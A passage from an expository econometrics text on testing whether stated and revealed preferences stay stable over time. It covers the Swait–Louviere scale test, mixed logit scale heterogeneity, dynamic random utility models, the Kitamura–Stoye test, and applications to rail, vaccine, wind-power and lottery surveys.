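| Reserved seat | 0.50 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

In version A, all four coefficients roughly double, as they would if the noise level halved. In version B, three of them double and the coefficient for time stays the same.

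The investigator fits three models to the two surveys. The first has separate coefficients for each survey. The second uses one set of weights for both surveys and adds a parameter for the noise in the second survey relative to the first. Swait and Louviere's method estimates this parameter by trying many values and keeping the one that fits best. The third also uses one set of weights but assumes equal noise in both surveys. The results for version A might be as follows.

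| Model | Free parameters | With four attributes | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate coefficients | 2K | 8 | −930.0 |
| Common weights, noise free to differ | K + 1 | 5 | −930.4 |
| Common weights, equal noise | K | 4 | −948.4 |

The test of weights compares the first two models. Twice the difference in their log-likelihoods is 0.8, with 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom. This is below the 5% critical value of 7.81, so the data are consistent with common weights. The investigator can now test for equal noise by comparing the last two models. This statistic is 36.0 with one degree of freedom, above the critical value of 3.84, so the noise fell. With T periods, the test of weights has (K − 1)(T − 1) degrees of freedom and the test of noise has T − 1.

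With version B, the test of weights would reject the hypothesis that the weights stayed the same if the samples were large enough, and the investigator should then stop before testing for a change in noise. The noise and the weight on time might both have halved, or both might have stayed the same while the other three weights doubled. The first account involves fewer changes, but both fit the data equally well, so the investigator can't tell whether the noise changed without assuming which weights stayed fixed.

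Published studies do not always count the degrees of freedom this way. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, estimated 10 coefficients in each period but used 11 degrees of freedom for the test of weights instead of the correct 9. Using too many degrees of freedom makes a change harder to detect.

The investigator can find which attribute is responsible for a rejection by drawing a state-trace graph that plots coefficients instead of log-odds, with one point for each attribute instead of each pair of options. In version A, the points lie close to a straight line through the origin with a slope of 2. In version B, the point for time falls well off that line. The choice of units doesn't affect whether a point lies on the line, because switching from minutes to hours multiplies both coefficients for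 time by 60, which only moves the point along the straight line that joins it to the origin.

The graph can also show an initial bias. Many surveys let people choose to change nothing, and the model gives this option its own constant. If people pick it purely out of habit, the constant is a bias and stays the same while the other coefficients double. An investigator who suspects this can estimate the constant separately in each period and test only the remaining weights. The attributes then determine the noise ratio, so two periods with different noise levels are enough to separate the bias from the utility of changing nothing. The softmax process needed more periods because every option could have its own bias.

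### Willingness to pay

Dividing one coefficient by another removes the noise level. If one of the attributes is a price, the result is the amount of money that people would give up for one more unit of another attribute:

willingness to pay for k = −(β_k/λ_t) / (β_price/λ_t) = −β_k/β_price

In the first rail survey, passengers would pay $0.40 to save a minute, $8 to avoid a change of train and $5 for a reserved seat. In version A of the second survey, the amounts are $0.37, $7.38 and $4.95, which are close enough for sampling error to explain the differences. In version B, the value of a minute falls to $0.20 and the other two amounts stay the same.

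If passengers become richer and care half as much about money, the amounts they would pay for speed, comfort and convenience will all double, even though their views on these three things have not changed. The investigator should therefore also compare ratios that leave out price, such as how many extra minutes of travel people would accept to avoid changing trains.

Ratios are also imprecise when the price coefficient is close to zero. Models that let weights vary between people can make this worse. In Brouwer and colleagues' first survey, the price coefficient was normally distributed with a mean of −0.013 and a standard deviation of 0.028. Taken literally, this means that 32% of people would rather pay more. Brouwer and colleagues estimated willingness to pay directly in a separate model, which avoids dividing by such a coefficient.

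### What repeated surveys have found

Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, asked 172 people in central Germany the same five questions about wind power twice, eleven months apart. Each question offered one free programme and two that restricted wind farms in return for a surcharge on electricity bills. People gave the same answer 59% of the time. The test of whether the weights were the same both times gave a statistic of 75.4, far above the critical value of 18.3 for 11 coefficients, so it rejected common weights.

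Yet the two sets of coefficients are similar. If we divide each difference by its standard error, square the results and add them up, the total is about 11 for 11 coefficients, roughly what chance would produce if the estimates were independent. The problem may be how the pooled model handles changes of mind. The models include a random term for how much each person favours restricting wind power at all. If the pooled model gave each person one such term for both years, while the separate models allowed a new one each year, the pooled model would fit badly whenever people changed their minds. People switched from the free programme to a paid one in 118 cases and the other way in 96. These switches nearly cancel out in the averages, but a model with one fixed attitude per person cannot explain them.

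Liebe and colleagues also concluded that choices were slightly less noisy the second time, reporting a ratio of 1.08 that differed significantly from 1. Their log-likelihoods do not support this. Allowing the noise to differ improved the log-likelihood only from −1444.31 to −1444.13, which gives a likelihood-ratio statistic of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.55. Their reported t-value of 7.49 seems to come from testing whether the ratio differs from 0 rather than from 1.

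Only one of eight willingness-to-pay estimates changed significantly. The monthly surcharge people would accept to keep turbines 1,500 metres from homes, instead of 750, fell from €1.90 to €0.93. Even if nothing had changed, eight independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one significant result 34% of the time.

Brouwer and colleagues followed people for longer. In 2012 they asked 1,000 people in German-speaking Switzerland six questions about upgrading sewage works to remove traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals. They repeated the questions after 6 and 24 months, and 131 people answered all three surveys. The table gives the results of the test of weights, with p-values for the 11 degrees of freedom they used and for the correct nine.

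| Surveys compared | People | Statistic | p-value with 11 | p-value with 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and 6 months | 304 | 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Start and 24 months | 245 | 10.3 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Start and 6 months | 131 | 21.8 | 0.026 | 0.010 |
| Start and 24 months | 131 | 15.3 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 6 and 24 months | 131 | 13.6 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

The correction does not change any result at the 5% level. None of the five tests of noise found a significant difference. The one rejection of common weights is hard to interpret as a real change in taste, since the 131 people were among the 304 whose weights hardly changed over the same six months. However, the test treats the two surveys as independent samples. When the same people answer both, any peculiarities in the sample affect both surveys and make the two sets of coefficients more alike, so the test may miss modest changes.

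Brouwer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that willingness to pay had changed. For the 131 people, the average value of reducing the environmental risk throughout Switzerland fell from 103 francs a year to 77, then rose to 87, and they report that all three differences were significant. This is hard to reconcile with their confidence intervals. The intervals for the last two averages are 50–104 and 60–114 francs. The test statistic of −20 for the difference between them would require the errors in the two estimates to be almost perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, none of the three differences would be significant. Among the 304 people, the average rose from 106 to 141 francs over the same six months. The study seems to have measured willingness to pay too imprecisely to show whether it was stable.

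Individual answers were less stable than the average weights. People repeated their earlier choice 59% to 63% of the time between surveys, but 80% of the time when a question reappeared within the first survey. The true-and-error model predicts this pattern if preferences change between sessions, though people may also have remembered their answer from a few minutes earlier.

In *Stability of Stated Preferences* (2023), Luyten and Kessels found a clearer change in weights. In December 2019, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, they asked people in Flanders to choose which vaccination programmes the government should fund. They repeated the survey in April 2020, during the first lockdown, and 612 people answered both times. Between the surveys, the average coefficient for each death prevented fell by 31%, while those for eradicating a disease and for being certain that a vaccine works both rose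 by 15%. A change in noise alone would have moved all three in the same direction. The average coefficients imply that the prospect of eradication counted as much as preventing about 79 deaths in December and 131 in April.

Luyten and Kessels found only a minor difference in noise between the surveys. Before comparing them, they removed people who failed checks for careless answering, about 40% of the first sample and 27% of the second, so noise in the raw answers may have differed more. They considered the changes in preference small for such an extreme change in circumstances.

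More recent studies also used Covid-19 vaccines. *Stability of preferences in longitudinal stated preference surveys* (2026) reports on three waves of surveys in nine countries. Preferences were mostly consistent, but the weights on particular attributes changed in ways that differed between countries. Tran, Maris and Hess (2025), in *Temporal stability of preferences*, sorted people in Australia and New Zealand into three types: impatient, price-sensitive and hesitant about vaccines. The probability of staying in the same type through all three waves was about 0.6 in both countries. The researchers described preferences as stable, but over a third of people would have changed type at least once.

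People who return for a second survey may not be typical. *Preference Stability and Choice Consistency in Discrete Choice Experiments* found that those who took the retest had already been more consistent than others in the first survey. Comparing everyone in the first survey with those who came back could therefore show a fall in noise even if no individual had become less noisy. Comparing only people who answered both surveys avoids this error, but the results may overstate how stable everyone else is.

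### Differences in noise between people

Noise may differ between people as well as between periods. The standard mixed logit model gives each person their own weights, usually drawn from normal distributions. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) adds a noise level for each person. Its model includes, as special cases, the mixed logit and a model in which people have the same weights and differ only in noise.

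They fitted all three models to ten sets of survey data about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. By the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, the generalised model was best for seven data sets and the noise-only model for the other three. Allowing for differences in noise helped explain the choices of people who decided almost entirely on one attribute and of people who chose nearly at random. These differences accounted for more of the improvement in fit for medical procedures and mobile phones than for the simpler products, perhaps because complicated options are harder to judge.

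Hess and Rose conclude in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* that the two cannot be separated. A person's choices depend only on their coefficients, and each coefficient is a weight divided by a noise level. Someone with low noise has large coefficients for everything, but so does someone who cares strongly about everything. Across a population, differences in noise therefore look exactly like correlated differences in taste.

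The logarithm of a coefficient's size is the logarithm of the weight minus the logarithm of the noise level. If noise is independent of the weights, variation in log-noise therefore adds the same amount to the variance of every log-coefficient and to the covariance between any two. Suppose that weights and noise levels are lognormally distributed, and that the log-coefficients for price and quality each have a variance of 0.5, with a covariance of 0.2. Everyone might have the same noise level, with a correlation of 0.4 between the two log-weights, or the log-weights might be independent, each with a variance of 0.3, and log-noise might have a variance of 0.2. Any variance of log-noise from 0 to 0.35 fits equally well. Even a million choices from each person, which would give precise estimates of everyone's coefficients, would not narrow this range.

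Fiebig and colleagues accept that saying people differ only in noise is equivalent to saying that all their weights rise and fall in proportion. They favour the generalised model because it fits better. They add that noise is always positive, so differences in noise cannot change the sign of a weight, whereas a normal distribution always includes both signs. Hess and Rose reply that the better fit shows only that the generalised model allows more flexible distributions of coefficients. Hess and Rose are right about identification, but the results of Fiebig and colleagues are still a good reason to use flexible distributions for prediction. They are also a good reason to let coefficients be correlated, since a model with uncorrelated coefficients treats differences in noise as differences in what people care about.

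This argument does not undermine the Swait–Louviere test, because in that test the noise depends on the period, which the investigator can observe. But the test assumes that the distribution of weights is the same in both periods. In a mixed logit model, a change in noise must therefore multiply the means and standard deviations of the coefficients by the same factor, which is why Brouwer and colleagues' ten coefficients included five means and five standard deviations.

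### Random choosers and the choice of baseline

The test of weights can also pass wrongly when people in the second period choose at random. All their true coefficients are then zero, so the pooled model fits perfectly by making the noise in that period infinite, and the investigator concludes that tastes stayed the same while noise rose. In *Discrete choice models* (2016), Davis, Burton and Kragt confirmed this with 5,000 simulated pairs of samples, in which one sample had real preferences and the other chose at random. An analyst could wrongly conclude that the two samples shared the same preferences if the model let their noise differ.

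Analysts usually report one set of coefficients from such a model, for a baseline group whose noise level they set to 1. The choice of baseline is arbitrary and does not affect the fit, but it can change readers' conclusions. Suppose the fare coefficient is −0.10 in one group and the other group is 20 times as noisy. If the first group is the baseline, the reported coefficient is −0.10, and everyone seems to dislike high fares. If the second group is the baseline, it is −0.005, and fares seem hardly to matter.

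The statistical significance can change too. The analyst converts coefficients from the first group to the second by multiplying them by the ratio of noise levels, here 0.05. If that ratio has a standard error of 0.04, it is not significantly different from zero, and neither is any coefficient for the second group. Davis and colleagues found that the precision of the estimated ratio affects the interpretation more than its size does. They recommend reporting the ratio for every group, along with each group's own coefficients. The published version, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, gives examples of researchers misreading their results in this way.

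An investigator should therefore check that choices in each period are better than random before testing for common weights. If they are not, the data cannot show whether tastes stayed the same.

### Two cases from research on risk

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* reports an average reliability of only 0.25 for behavioural measures of risk attitudes. Because these measures are noisy, it is especially important to separate noise from preference when using them.

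In many models of risky choice, one number r measures a person's risk aversion, and the utility of x dollars is x^(1−r)/(1 − r), or ln x when r is 1. The analyst then adds noise as in the logit model. The economists Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proved in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (2018) that, in common models of this kind, a more risk-averse person need not be more likely to choose the safer option. In the following example, the noise level is 0.1 and the person chooses between $40 for sure and an even chance of $100 or $10.

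| Risk aversion r | Sure amount worth as much as the gamble | Probability of choosing $40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $43.30 | 1% |
| 1 | $31.60 | 91% |
| 2 | $18.20 | 57% |
| 3 | $14.10 | 51% |

A person with r = 2 would swap the gamble for just over $18, yet the model predicts that 43% of the time they will choose it over $40. Raising r makes the gamble less attractive, but it also shrinks all the differences in utility. At r = 2, the utilities of $10, $40 and $100 are −0.1, −0.025 and −0.01, so the differences between them are small relative to the noise.

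A person who chooses the $40 57% of the time could therefore have an r of either 0.65 or 2, even if the investigator knows the noise level. If that person chooses it 91% of the time in the next period, their risk aversion may have risen from 0.65 or fallen from 2. Apesteguia and Ballester solve this by making r itself random. The person draws a value of r for each choice and takes the $40 whenever that value exceeds about 0.64. Shifting the distribution of r upwards then never makes the person less likely to choose the $40.

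Errors can also look like risk aversion because of how an experimenter lays out the questions. A price list is a set of rows, each with a choice between a safe and a risky option, and the number of safe choices measures risk aversion. Consider someone who truly prefers the safe option in two of ten rows but picks the wrong option in each row with probability e. Their expected number of safe choices is

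2(1 − e) + 8e = 2 + 6e

If someone prefers the safe option in two rows of a ten-row list and chooses the option they like less with probability e in each row, the expected number of safe choices is 2 + 6e. With an error rate of 20%, this is 3.2, so the person looks more risk-averse than they are. If they prefer the safe option in eight rows, the expected number is 8 − 6e, which is 6.8 at the same error rate, and they look less risk-averse than they are. The bias disappears only when they prefer the safe option in exactly half of the rows.

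*Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability* (Ola Andersson, Håkan Holm and colleagues, 2016) shows how random errors can be mistaken for risk preferences. Earlier experiments had suggested that people with lower cognitive ability were more risk-averse. Andersson and colleagues gave a large sample of Danes two kinds of price list, on which errors biased measured risk aversion in opposite directions. Lower ability was associated with more apparent risk aversion on one kind and less on the other. They concluded that cognitive ability was related to random errors, and that its apparent link with risk preferences might be spurious.

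The same design can help compare periods. Suppose a tighter deadline raises the error rate from 5% to 20%. The expected number of safe choices will rise from 2.3 to 3.2 on the first list and fall from 7.7 to 6.8 on the second. If risk aversion increased and the error rate stayed the same, the number would instead rise on both lists, or at least not fall on either.

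## Using who chose what in each period

The tests so far compare choice frequencies between periods. If a group answers the same question twice, the frequencies show how many people picked an option each time, but not whether they were the same people. Suppose 60% choose option a over option b in January, and 60% do so again in June. At least three patterns of individual choices fit these figures.

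| | a both times | a, then b | b, then a | b both times | Switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 60% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| June choices are independent of January's | 36% | 24% | 24% | 16% | 48% |
| As many switch as possible | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 80% |

Between 0% and 80% of people may therefore have switched. If the share choosing a had risen to 75%, the range would be 15% to 65%. To find the actual figure, the investigator needs joint choice frequencies, the shares of people who made each possible sequence of choices. In Liebe and colleagues' wind-power surveys, for example, the overall frequencies shifted by only 22 answers, although 214 answers had changed.

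Joint frequencies also make it easier to tell a real change from chance. Suppose the number choosing a rises from 60 to 75 in a group of 100. This could happen because 15 people switched, all towards a, or because 65 switched, 40 towards a and 25 towards b. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 times in the first case and about 8% of the time in the second.

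People can switch choices without changing their preferences, because they also make errors. The true-and-error model uses repeated answers within a period to separate changes in preference from errors. With only one answer per period, the investigator has to make assumptions about where the randomness comes from.

### A model in which preferences can change

Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, develop a test for joint frequencies. In their dynamic random utility model, each person has a utility function in every period and picks the best option on the menu according to that period's function. For two periods and two menus A and B,

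P(a from A, then b from B) = Pr[a has the highest U₁ in A, and b has the highest U₂ in B]

where U₁ and U₂ are the person's utility functions in the two periods. The population contains some mixture of sequences (U₁, U₂), and the model places no restriction on how the functions are related over time. People's tastes can stay fixed, drift or reverse, and can do so differently for different people. With a single period, this is the ordinary random utility model.

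The model requires the mixture of sequences to be the same whichever menus people receive, so an early menu cannot alter later preferences. The share of people who choose a from {a, b} in June therefore must not depend on which menu they saw in January. Kashaev and colleagues call this condition "stability", but it can hold even if everyone's preferences change.

Assigning menus at random makes the groups that see different menus alike at the start, but a menu may still change people's preferences. Someone who first sees option c in January may discover that they like it, or may come to like whatever they chose. Either effect would violate the assumption.

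A link between a person's earlier and later choices does not show that the first influenced the second. Suppose 48% of people choose a in both January and June, 28% choose b both times, and 12% switch in each direction. Then 80% of those who chose a in January choose it in June, compared with 30% of those who chose b. This difference could arise because choosing a made people like it more, or because those who chose it in January already liked it and still did in June. As Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) explain in *Dynamic Random Utility*, choices reveal information about utilities that may be correlated over time.

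### The matrix of types

Only the ranking of options affects choices in this model, so a finite table can list every possible kind of person. With three options offered in pairs, there are six possible orderings in a single period. In the table below, each column is an ordering from best to worst, and a 1 means that a person with that ordering makes the choice in that row.

| Choice | abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
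|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a from {a, b} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b from {a, b} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a from {a, c} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c from {a, c} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b from {b, c} | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| c from {b, c} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Call this matrix M, and let ν be the list of the shares of people with each ordering. The choice probabilities ρ are then

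ρ = Mν

The first row, for example, gives P(a,b) as the combined share of abc, acb and cab. A random utility model fits a period's probabilities if some list of non-negative shares solves this equation.

An investigator can check this without finding the shares, by using the triangle condition:

P(a,b) + P(b,c) ≥ P(a,c)

Anyone who ranks a above c must also rank a above b, or b above c, or both. The share of people who choose a over c therefore cannot exceed the share who choose a over b plus the share who choose b over c. This must hold for every labelling of the three options. Swapping a and c gives the triangle inequality that Cha and colleagues used, and together the two versions require P(a,b) + P(b,c) + P(c,a) to lie between 1 and 2. For choices between pairs from up to five options, the triangle conditions are also sufficient.

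With two periods, each type of person is a pair of orderings, one for January and one for June, so there are 6 × 6 = 36 types. Each row is now a pair of choices, such as "a from {a, b}, then c from {b, c}". To fill in the new matrix, the investigator multiplies the one-period entries. A person who ranks abc in January and cba in June has a 1 in this row, because both entries are 1. Someone who keeps the ordering abc has a 0, because they would choose b in June. The matrix of all such products is the Kronecker product M ⊗ M. Kashaev and colleagues prove that the dynamic model fits exactly when some non-negative ν solves

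ρ = (M ⊗ M)ν

where ρ now contains joint probabilities. A third period multiplies the matrix by M again and gives 216 types.

The June choices of people who made a particular choice in January must also satisfy the triangle condition, since these people still have an ordering in June. Applying the condition to both periods at once produces further inequalities. With three options, all these inequalities together are still not sufficient, because different mixtures of the six orderings can give the same one-period probabilities. Kashaev and colleagues show how to derive the missing conditions, but searching for the shares ν directly is easier in practice.

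### Where stable preferences fit in

Constant preferences are a special case in which each person has the same ordering in January and June. Only six of the 36 types remain, such as (abc, abc) and (acb, acb). Each person's choices must then pass the standard test for a single fixed ordering, with no changed answers and no cycles. The population can be any mixture of these six types.

The table compares this case with weaker assumptions, if 60% of people choose a over b in January.

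| Assumption | Share choosing a over b in June | People who switch |
|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps one ordering | 60% | 0% |
| Each person draws a new ordering in June from the same mixture | 60% | 48% |
| The mixture stays the same, with any link between a person's orderings | 60% | 0% to 80% |
| Dynamic random utility | Anything from 0% to 100% | Anything from 0% to 100% |

The unchanging mixture hypothesis covers the first three rows. The last row includes a population in which everyone reverses their preference. If everyone shares one menu in January and one in June, the dynamic model fits any data, because a change in preference can explain every switch. Kashaev and colleagues point out that testing the model requires at least two different sequences of menus. Passing the test shows only that people could have had an ordering in each period, with a distribution that did not depend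 on the menus, so it is not evidence of stable preferences.

### Why each period can pass when the whole fails

Opposite cycles can cancel out across a population, as they did across blocks in Birnbaum's example. Suppose half the population always choose a over b, b over c and c over a, while the other half always choose the reverse. Each option in every pair is then chosen half the time, so each period's frequencies satisfy the triangle condition.

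The joint frequencies reveal the cycles. Choosing a over b, b over c or c over a is a "forward" choice. A person with an ordering makes a forward choice from at most two of the three pairs. One pair in January and one in June make nine possible combinations, and such a person would choose forward both times in at most 2 × 2 = 4 of them, even if the ordering changes between the two months. If everyone has an ordering in each period and the investigator assigns the combinations at random, at most 4/9 of people, or 44%, can choose forward in both periods, but here 50% do.

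The data can also fail the test by violating the assumption about menus. In an example from Kashaev and colleagues, half the people choose a certain option in the first period if one menu follows, but two-thirds choose it if a different menu follows. A mixture of orderings can explain the first-period choices in either case, but each case needs a different mixture. When the researchers simulated this example, the test rejected the dynamic model every time, even with only 200 people for each sequence of menus.

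If the dynamic model is correct, a random utility model fits every period separately. But it may not fit the combined data when an investigator pools the periods and ignores the dates, as researchers often do to get enough variety of menus. Suppose a survey offers only {a, b} in the first month, when 70% choose a, only {b, c} in the second, when 70% choose b, and only {a, c} in the third, when 70% choose c. Everyone may have had an ordering each month, with tastes changing in between. But the pooled rates add up to 2.1, above the limit of 2, so the investigator would wrongly conclude that some people had no ordering.

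The false rejection occurs because each rate comes from a month with a different mixture of orderings. If the investigator offers every pair equally often in every month, each pooled rate is an average over the same three mixtures. That average is also a mixture of orderings, so the false rejection disappears. But a single mixture would then fit the pooled rates even if tastes had changed, so pooling cannot show that preferences were constant, even in a well-designed survey.

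### The Kitamura–Stoye test

Because of sampling error, no mixture of types will fit the observed frequencies exactly. In *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016), the econometricians Yuichi Kitamura and Jörg Stoye developed the standard test of whether the misfit is larger than chance would produce. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues, 2018) sets out the procedure step by step.

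The investigator first finds the non-negative shares ν that minimize the distance between the predicted and observed frequencies. This distance is the sum of squared differences, each divided by an estimate of its sampling variance. The test statistic is the minimum distance multiplied by the sample size, so it is zero if a mixture fits perfectly.

The investigator uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data, to find out how large the statistic could be by chance if the model were true. The observed frequencies may lie outside the range that the model allows, so the investigator shifts each new sample's frequencies to centre them on the best-fitting ones, which makes the model true in the simulation. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if the original statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

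A simple bootstrap falsely rejects the model too often when the true frequencies lie on the edge of what the model allows, for instance when three rates add up to exactly 2. The observed rates may add up to 1.97 by chance, and the bootstrap would then treat the limit as far away and underestimate how often samples cross it. Kitamura and Stoye therefore require every type to have at least a tiny positive share, a minimum that shrinks as the sample grows. This moves the edge slightly inwards, so the bootstrap treats nearly binding limits as binding.

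The test needs large samples to detect small violations. In one of Kitamura and Stoye's simulations of a population that violated the model, the test rejected the model 33% of the time with 100 observations per menu and 98% of the time with 1,000.

### An application to lotteries

Kashaev and colleagues applied the test to choices that Aguiar and colleagues had collected from 2,135 people in the United States. The participants worked through an online experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in August and September 2018, for an average payment of $1.09. The three lotteries had prizes in tokens:

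| Lottery | Prizes | Average prize |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 50 or 0, equally likely | 25 |
| Safe | 30 or 10, equally likely | 20 |
| Mixed | 50, 30, 10 or 0, equally likely | 22.5 |

Each person chose once from each of the three pairs, in random order, so the "periods" are the first, second and third choices in a single sitting. About 356 people faced each of the six possible orders. Participants had already seen the lotteries in an earlier part of the experiment, which made it less likely that they were still working out what the options were.

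Constant preferences allow any set of three choices except a cycle, and 8% of people chose in a cycle. Kashaev and colleagues conclude that constant utility cannot explain the whole sample's behaviour. They did not reject the dynamic model (Kitamura–Stoye test, p = 0.72).

They also tested a version of the dynamic model in which every utility function obeys expected utility. The mixed lottery is a 50–50 mix of the other two, so expected utility places it between them and allows only two strict orderings, risky–mixed–safe and safe–mixed–risky. In each period, the shares of people choosing risky over safe, risky over mixed, and mixed over safe should then all be equal. The test rejected this version, with a p-value below 0.001, even though the model lets tastes change freely.

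### Could random error explain the result?

The rejection of constant utility allows for no error, so a single cycle would have been enough. Suppose instead that everyone has one fixed ordering and picks the wrong option with probability e on each pair, independently. A person who ranks the options abc chooses in a cycle if they err only on a and c, or if they err on both neighbouring pairs and get a and c right. The probability is

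(1 − e)²e + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

This equals 8% when e is about 9%. Birnbaum estimated an error rate of 12% for one of his questions about gambles, so mistakes at an ordinary rate could have produced every cycle in the sample.

The same 8% is consistent with much less stable preferences. A person who draws an ordering completely at random for each choice would choose in a cycle only 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are cycles. If 32% of people did this and the rest had fixed preferences and made no errors, 8% of the sample would still choose in a cycle. Three choices from three different pairs are too few to distinguish these explanations. The experiment also didn't measure switching directly, because it never showed anyone the same pair twice.

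We also cannot tell from the dynamic model's success whether choices vary because people make mistakes or because their preferences change. A person who always ranks the options abc and errs 9% of the time on each pair makes choices with exactly the same probabilities as someone who never errs but has the ordering cba 9% of the time and abc otherwise. Since each period contains only one choice, no amount of such data could distinguish them. Kashaev and colleagues accept that mistakes in evaluating the lotteries may cause the cycles, and they interpret such mistakes as random shocks to taste. They add that learning or fatigue could make a person's mistakes correlated over time, which the dynamic model also permits.

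Equal error rates cannot explain the rejection of expected utility, because reversing one of its two orderings gives the other. But people might err more often on the two pairs that include the mixed lottery, because under expected utility the gap between that lottery and either of the others is half as large as the gap between risky and safe. Such unequal error rates could explain the rejection, since they would make the three shares differ even if nobody's preferences changed.

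Some errors can make even people with stable preferences violate the general dynamic model. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give an example of a person who errs most often when choosing between a and c. A population of such people would violate the triangle condition in every period, and with enough data the Kitamura–Stoye test would reject the model.

Kashaev and colleagues used simulations to check that their test was powerful enough for this experiment. In one simulated population, three rates that should add up to no more than 2 added up to 2.1 in each period. The test rejected the model 25% of the time with 10 people per order of menus and 99.5% of the time with 175. The real sample was about twice that size, so the test would probably have detected such a violation. But these simulated choices already violated the triangle condition within each period, so the simulations do not show how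 well the test would detect a population that passes in each period separately and fails only when the periods are tested together.

If preferences can change between choices, the model also allows up to half of the sample in this design to choose in a cycle. That is twice the share expected if everyone chose by tossing a coin, so a cycle rate of 8% was unlikely to lead to a rejection.

### When nobody appears in both groups

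Sometimes an investigator wants to know whether preferences differ between two conditions but never observes the same person in both. Economists who study households face this problem when they test the common assumption that people have the same preferences whether they live alone or with a partner. Surveys record what single people buy and what couples buy together, but usually not how a couple divides its purchases.

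Hubner (2026), in *It's complicated*, tests the assumption without following anyone into or out of a relationship. Hubner groups a couple with a single man and a single woman, and calls the group a configuration. The singles' purchases at different prices partly reveal their preferences. Hubner then checks whether the couple's purchases could result from a rational joint decision if the husband had the single man's preferences and the wife had the single woman's. If not, at least one spouse must have different preferences from their single counterpart, and the configuration is not "preference-stable".

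People differ, so a single mismatch proves nothing about a population. Hubner therefore sorts households into types according to their purchases over several periods, and tests whether any mixture of preference-stable configurations could produce the observed shares of each type among couples, single men and single women. Such a mixture can exist only if each kind of preference is common enough among singles to account for the preferences of people with partners. Finding the mixture has the same mathematical form as finding ν in a random utility model, so Hubner can use Kitamura and Stoye's theory to judge the misfit.

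The method also needs assumptions about how couples form. One is anonymity, which means that people choose partners for their characteristics, not their identity. If two men swapped all their characteristics, they would also swap partners. Another is a form of exchangeability, which limits how one person's preferences can depend on another's.

Hubner applied the test to household surveys from the Netherlands, Russia and Spain, and rejected preference stability in all three. This is evidence against using single people's preferences as a stand-in for those of husbands and wives. It does not show that anyone's preferences changed when they found a partner, because, as Hubner notes, the people who form couples can differ systematically from those who stay single. If nearly everyone who enjoys cooking at home finds a partner, for example, there may be too few such people among singles for the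 mixture to fit. A mistaken assumption about how couples make decisions could also cause a rejection.

Passing the test would not have shown that individuals' preferences were stable either. If half of all single people preferred eating out and half preferred cooking, and everyone reversed their preference on moving in with a partner, single people and couples would both be evenly divided. An investigator would have to observe the same people before and after the move to detect that change or rule it out.

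## Comparing ways of asking when people differ

The two periods can also differ in how people are asked about the same options. An experimenter can ask people to choose between two gambles or to say what each one is worth to them. If the same preferences produce both answers, people should usually choose the gamble they value more highly.

### Choosing and valuing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported experiments with pairs of gambles, in which one gamble offered a high chance of a moderate prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, while few did the opposite. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott made these preference reversals well known in their field in 1979.

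Let P_c be the share of people who choose the safer option, and P_v the share whose valuations favour it. People who favour it by both methods count towards both shares, so the difference between the shares depends only on those who reverse:

P_c − P_v = (share who choose safer but value riskier more) − (share who choose riskier but value safer more)

If 40% of people reverse in the first way and 10% in the second, P_c exceeds P_v by 30 percentage points.

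Later experiments compared a single choice with the same choice as one row of a price list. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, by Ted O'Donoghue, Charles Sprenger and colleagues, collects the results. In a 2019 study by Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 77% of people took $3 for sure over an 80% chance of $4 when they saw only that question, but 55% did when it was part of a list. With both probabilities halved, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference that could be due to chance. Brown and Healy (2018) found a small difference in the other direction, with 44% for the single question and 48% for the list.

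Many psychologists concluded from such gaps that people have no stable preferences to report and construct them when asked. Economists who worked with price lists more often concluded that one of the methods measures preferences badly, and Freeman and colleagues argued for trusting the single choices. Both conclusions assume that stable preferences would make the two shares equal.

### How stable people can produce different averages

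O'Donoghue and colleagues show that this assumption is wrong if the methods are not equally noisy. In their model, a gamble is worth y* to a person, who compares it with a sure amount y. Noise ε_c affects the person's choice and noise ε_v affects the valuation. The person takes the sure amount if y exceeds y* + ε_c, and states a valuation of y* + ε_v. The chances that each method favours the sure amount are therefore

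P_c = F_c(y − y*) and P_v = F_v(y − y*)

where F_c and F_v are the cumulative distributions of the two kinds of noise. If these are identical, the chances are equal. If each kind of noise is symmetric around zero, both chances must be on the same side of one half, as the one-half rule requires, but they can be far apart.

Even that restriction can fail for averages over different people. Suppose a population has equal numbers of two kinds of people, all with stable preferences.

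| | Chooses the safer option | Valuation favours the safer option |
|---|---|---|
| First kind | 90% | 60% |
| Second kind | 45% | 10% |
| Average | 67.5% | 35% |

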